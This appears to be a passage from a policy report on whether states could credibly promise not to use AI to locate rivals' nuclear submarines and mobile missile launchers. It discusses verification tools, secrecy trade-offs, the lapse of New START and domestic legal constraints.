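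Outsiders are most likely to learn about secret software through leaks. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He proposes rewarding them as the American securities regulator does, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

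A leak can prove that a state cheated, but the absence of leaks is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose a rival starts out thinking that cheating is as likely as not, and that any cheating would have a 20% chance of leaking each year. After five years without a leak, the rival should put the chance of cheating at about 25%. If the yearly chance of a leak is only 2%, the estimate should still be about 47% after those five years.

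Even in open societies, a secret programme can run for years before it leaks. The American surveillance programme PRISM ran for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, secretly expanded its programme, and kept most of it hidden until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Two cases are too few to estimate a leak rate, but Russia and China could probably learn more from leaks about an American breach than the United States could about a Russian or Chinese one.

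### Inspecting computers and models

Nuclear inspectors have often relied on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this case with AI, where nobody has an equally objective test for what a system might do.

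Most recent work on verifying AI agreements therefore focuses on the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure a data centre's electricity use and similar signs of activity;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
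- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Each layer would cover the weak points of the others, though the technical layers still need years of development. But Baker and colleagues designed the system for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Classifying sonar contacts is a narrow military task, and they note that much smaller AI may often be enough for such tasks.

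Small systems are a problem for every scheme of this kind. Scher reports that researchers developed about half the algorithmic improvements behind two leading language models using the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that even data centres with a few hundred chips may be hard to exempt from monitoring, because better algorithms let each chip do more and operators can split a job between sites.

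Inspecting a state's computers would not prove that it was holding back. Scharre and Lamberth note that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build more missiles. The state would also have to let foreigners into some of its most secret buildings. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can have inspectors sent at short notice to any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher points out that no government has ever used this power.

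A state could reveal less by providing mathematical proofs than by allowing a visit. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to certify what data went into a model. At each step of training, the developer's computer records a compact fingerprint of the model before and after, together with a coded summary of the data. Each record depends on the one before it, so nobody can change an old entry without being detected. The system then repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they produce the recorded result. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the method slowed training by at most 19%.

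The random checks catch large frauds better than small ones. Suppose the system repeats 1% of steps and has no other way to notice a false one. A developer who falsified 500 steps would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsified ten would have about a 90% chance. Liu and Sharma add the fingerprints partly to make small changes harder to hide. They also assume that the developer cannot tamper with the software that signs the records, which is hard to rely on when the developer is an intelligence agency.

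Even a perfect certificate that a particular recording was not in the training data would be hard to use, because the rival has to know which recording to ask about. China does not know what American hydrophones have picked up. If it supplied its own recordings of its submarines, they would not match the American ones, and it would be giving the United States the data needed to hunt those submarines. The United States could publish all its training data, but that would reveal its sonar library.

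Auditors could ask broader questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes a system in which a developer commits to a fixed dataset and model, and auditors then request calculations on them without seeing either. Auditors might ask how many recordings carry the label "missile submarine", but a developer who had relabelled those recordings "unknown vessel, type 7" could truthfully answer that none do.

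Other proofs cover the use of a model rather than its training. They can show that a given answer came from a given model without revealing the model or its input. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), such proofs work for small models but are still far too slow for the largest ones. That limit matters less for sonar software, which can be small. But a proof about one program does not show that nobody ran a second program on the same data.

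A state could also train its models to refuse requests to look for missile submarines. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo such training. As Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification*, new tools could let governments prove some things about their AI without exposing secrets, but these proofs would cover only the models and computers that a government has declared. A government that wanted to cheat on this pledge would use undeclared ones.

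### The secrecy problem

A state that could not find a rival's submarines would struggle to prove it. It could show the rival its sensors and everything they had recorded, but the rival would then know where the sensors were and how to avoid them. Even one figure could reveal too much. If China learned how far away an American array could detect one of its ballistic-missile submarines, it could work out how much quieter to make them, and then quieten its attack submarines in the same way.

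A joint trial has similar drawbacks. The rival could send a submarine through an agreed stretch of sea and watch the hunters fail to find it. But the hunters would then have new recordings of the submarine, and they could have failed on purpose.

Trials like this can work for other weapons. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, suggest that the United States invite Russia to measure the top speed of an American missile interceptor during a test, using Russian instruments. They argue that knowing the speed would not help Russia defeat the interceptor. A sonar trial is harder to offer because a submarine captain who learned the sonar's range could avoid detection much more easily.

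The same study proposes that Russia and the United States let each other inspect empty warhead stores. The host could cover sensitive objects with shrouds, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that no shroud concealed nuclear material. This proves that the store holds no warheads without revealing much else, because a warhead contains material that a detector can find and the inspectors only have to search one site. The method would not work for a tracking program, because the program gives off no radiation and its owner can copy it to another building before the inspectors arrive.

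A navy that has found a weakness in a rival's submarines has reason to keep quiet, because it can use the weakness only until the rival finds out. From the late 1960s to 1985, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to Moscow. Soviet submarines became much quieter in those years, and American officials have blamed Walker for showing Moscow how easily the US Navy could track them. He was probably not the only cause, since Moscow also learned about the problem from daily operations at sea.

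Telling a rival about a weakness in its submarines might be an unusually convincing form of restraint. The rival could test the claim on its own submarines and fix the weakness, and no later government could take the information back. But the navy that disclosed the weakness might also lose a way of finding the rival's attack submarines, if they were built with the same machinery. The rival would still wonder whether that navy had kept another method secret.

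### Counting launchers without hunting them

Since the 1970s, arms control has depended on states watching each other's nuclear forces. Scher notes that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START let each side check the other's compliance by "national technical means", mostly satellites and other intelligence sensors, and barred each from interfering with the other's. A pledge not to use AI to locate mobile launchers could conflict with this monitoring, because software that counts launchers in an image also finds them.

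The conflict is much smaller at sea. The treaties limited missile submarines and their launch tubes, which satellites can count in port or in a shipyard, so nobody had to find a submarine on patrol to check the limits.

On land, START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, made launchers easier to find so that each side could count the other's. It confined deployed road-mobile launchers to "restricted areas" of no more than 5 square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Several times a year, either side could choose one of the other's bases and ask it to open the shelter roofs there and display the launchers to satellites.

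These rules left the launchers very exposed to a surprise attack. If one warhead disables every launcher within 3 kilometres, as assumed earlier, a single warhead could cover a whole restricted area. Ten warheads could therefore destroy 100 launchers, whereas an attacker who needed five warheads for each moving launcher would need 500. START I dealt with this by keeping the launchers easy to count in peacetime but letting either side disperse and hide them in a crisis, for as long as it thought necessary.

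A pledge could follow the same principle by allowing AI to count launchers at their bases but not to follow them after they left. However, watching the gate is also the most useful part of tracking, because it narrows the search to the traffic nearby. A state could reduce this danger by taking only one image of each base a day. That would be enough for a count but not for an attack, since a launcher that left just after one image could be as much as 960 kilometres away by the next. But if the state's satellites passed over every half hour, a rival would have only the state's word that analysts ignored the other images.

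Plans for future treaties make the problem harder. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) look for ways to verify nuclear limits when no country will admit another's inspectors. Under their proposal, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, states would use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's fixed and mobile launchers. Analysts would want AI for this task, but a broadly worded pledge would forbid them to use it.

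### What the end of New START changed

New START had lost most of its checks before it expired in February 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty originally provided for short-notice inspections, regular exchanges of data, displays of new weapons, and a ban on interfering with satellites and other technical means of monitoring. The two sides carried out 18 inspections a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, and Putin ended access in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia also stopped sending data and notifications that year, and the United States stopped in response.

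The treaty's expiry ended its limits and each side's promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. It also ended the joint commission, where either side could raise a suspicion in private. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty, calls that commission "all-important". A unilateral pledge would not give governments a similar place to ask about a strange cable or a new satellite.

American intelligence can still learn a lot without inspectors. In a report for 2024, the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this judgment came from national technical means, which include satellites. But *After New START* (2026) notes that satellites give less confidence than inspections do, and Russia no longer has a treaty obligation not to interfere with the satellites.

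This is mostly bad for a pledge. The United States now has more reason to use AI on images of Russian launchers, just to count them, and Russia has less reason to believe that counting is the only purpose. A pledge would also have to do more by itself, because no talks on new limits were under way when the treaty lapsed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). The lapse changed little for China, which had never accepted such limits or told Washington how many launchers it had.

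### How quickly each pledge could be undone

The table applies these points to the five forms of pledge set out earlier. The times are rough estimates.

| Pledge | What a rival could observe | How cheating would look | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intent to disarm | Speeches, published strategy and perhaps a leaked war plan | Like ordinary military planning, until an attack | None |
| No trailing | Attack submarines in port; noisy pursuers at sea | A quiet pursuer, or a captain who claims to have made a mistake | Days, while submarines travel |
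| No AI-assisted search in named areas | Ships and aircraft that enter the areas | Software that searches recordings made there or just outside | Hours for software, days for ships |
| No deployment of certain sensors | Satellite launches, cable-laying and some tests | A sensor hidden on a satellite or cable that has another purpose | Months to years |
| No data fusion | Almost nothing | Two existing databases joined on a classified network | Hours if the state kept the software, weeks or months if it did not |

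A rival would compare these times with how long it needs to protect its forces, which is months for launchers and perhaps years for submarines. It would probably have enough notice to protect its launchers if a state broke a promise not to build tracking satellites, but it might get no notice if the state broke a promise not to fuse data.

Reversal times for software are also likely to shrink. Scher expects AI to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A government could then rebuild a deleted tracking program faster and with fewer people, so fewer could leak it.

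### Is a promise that nobody can check worth making?

Harack and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a country about to acquire an unbeatable surprise-attack weapon might want to give it up, "if there is any possible way to do so". Otherwise a desperate enemy might strike while it still could. It is difficult to give up data fusion in a way that an enemy would recognise.

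States have sometimes kept agreements that had no formal checks. Scharre and Lamberth cite the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on poison gas, and find that legal status made little difference to whether such agreements lasted. They also count American and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons as a tacit agreement, though both countries had tested such weapons, which weakens the example. In their view, such agreements depend on each side being able to observe the other somehow and answer a violation in kind.

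A pledge on data fusion does badly by both measures. Soldiers know at once when an enemy uses gas, but a government could use a map of enemy submarines for years without anyone noticing, and the first visible sign might be the attack. Russia and China also could not easily answer in kind, because they have little chance of finding American submarines in the open ocean. Scharre and Lamberth add that early rules on a new technology tend to last longer when they address a weapon's purpose instead of its technical details, but outsiders cannot see the purpose of data fusion.

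Some benefits of restraint, such as avoiding the overconfidence that Horowitz warns about, do not depend on a rival seeing it. To gain the others, the state would have to make its promise awkward to break at home, in ways that a rival could observe.

Congress could forbid spending on software to locate missile submarines. It passed a similar law in 1993, barring research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, and repealed the ban ten years later. A foreign government can read both a law and its repeal, which makes a law better evidence than a speech. But a law is still weak evidence about a secret programme. Patell and Guest note that a president can limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress.

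*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) suggests how a legislature might oversee secret military AI. The executive would have to confirm that it had reviewed certain uses and report its conclusion, while the evidence stayed classified. The paper acknowledges that an executive could escape this duty by never making the finding that triggers it. The Pentagon could likewise avoid the duty by deciding that its software looked only for attack submarines. Congress could make this harder by requiring a certificate every year, whatever the Pentagon had found. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions sign such statements, so that one loyal official could not sign alone.

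Bureaucratic habit might restrain a state for longer than a law would. If no office has the job of locating missile submarines, nobody builds a career on it or asks for more money to do it, and a new government has to assemble a team before it can start. Clear orders also help. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter, and Scher cites this as a model for leaders who want staff to take a restriction seriously. A rival would see little of this, and a determined president could override it.

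Limits on hardware would persuade a rival more than limits on software, because software cannot recover data that no sensor collected. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states limit features that others can see and that are hard to change, such as a weapon's size or endurance, even when their real concern is the AI inside it. For mobile launchers, a state could limit its radar satellites so that 24-minute gaps remain between passes. Cutting the gap to five minutes would take about five times as many satellites, and other states would see them being launched.

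Without the missing satellites, the state would also be less able to watch tanks, ships and conventional missiles. Commercial satellites might fill part of the gap, so the state would have to stop its military from buying their images for this purpose, which would be another promise about software. But the state would find it hard to break its word until it had launched the missing satellites, which would take a year or more.
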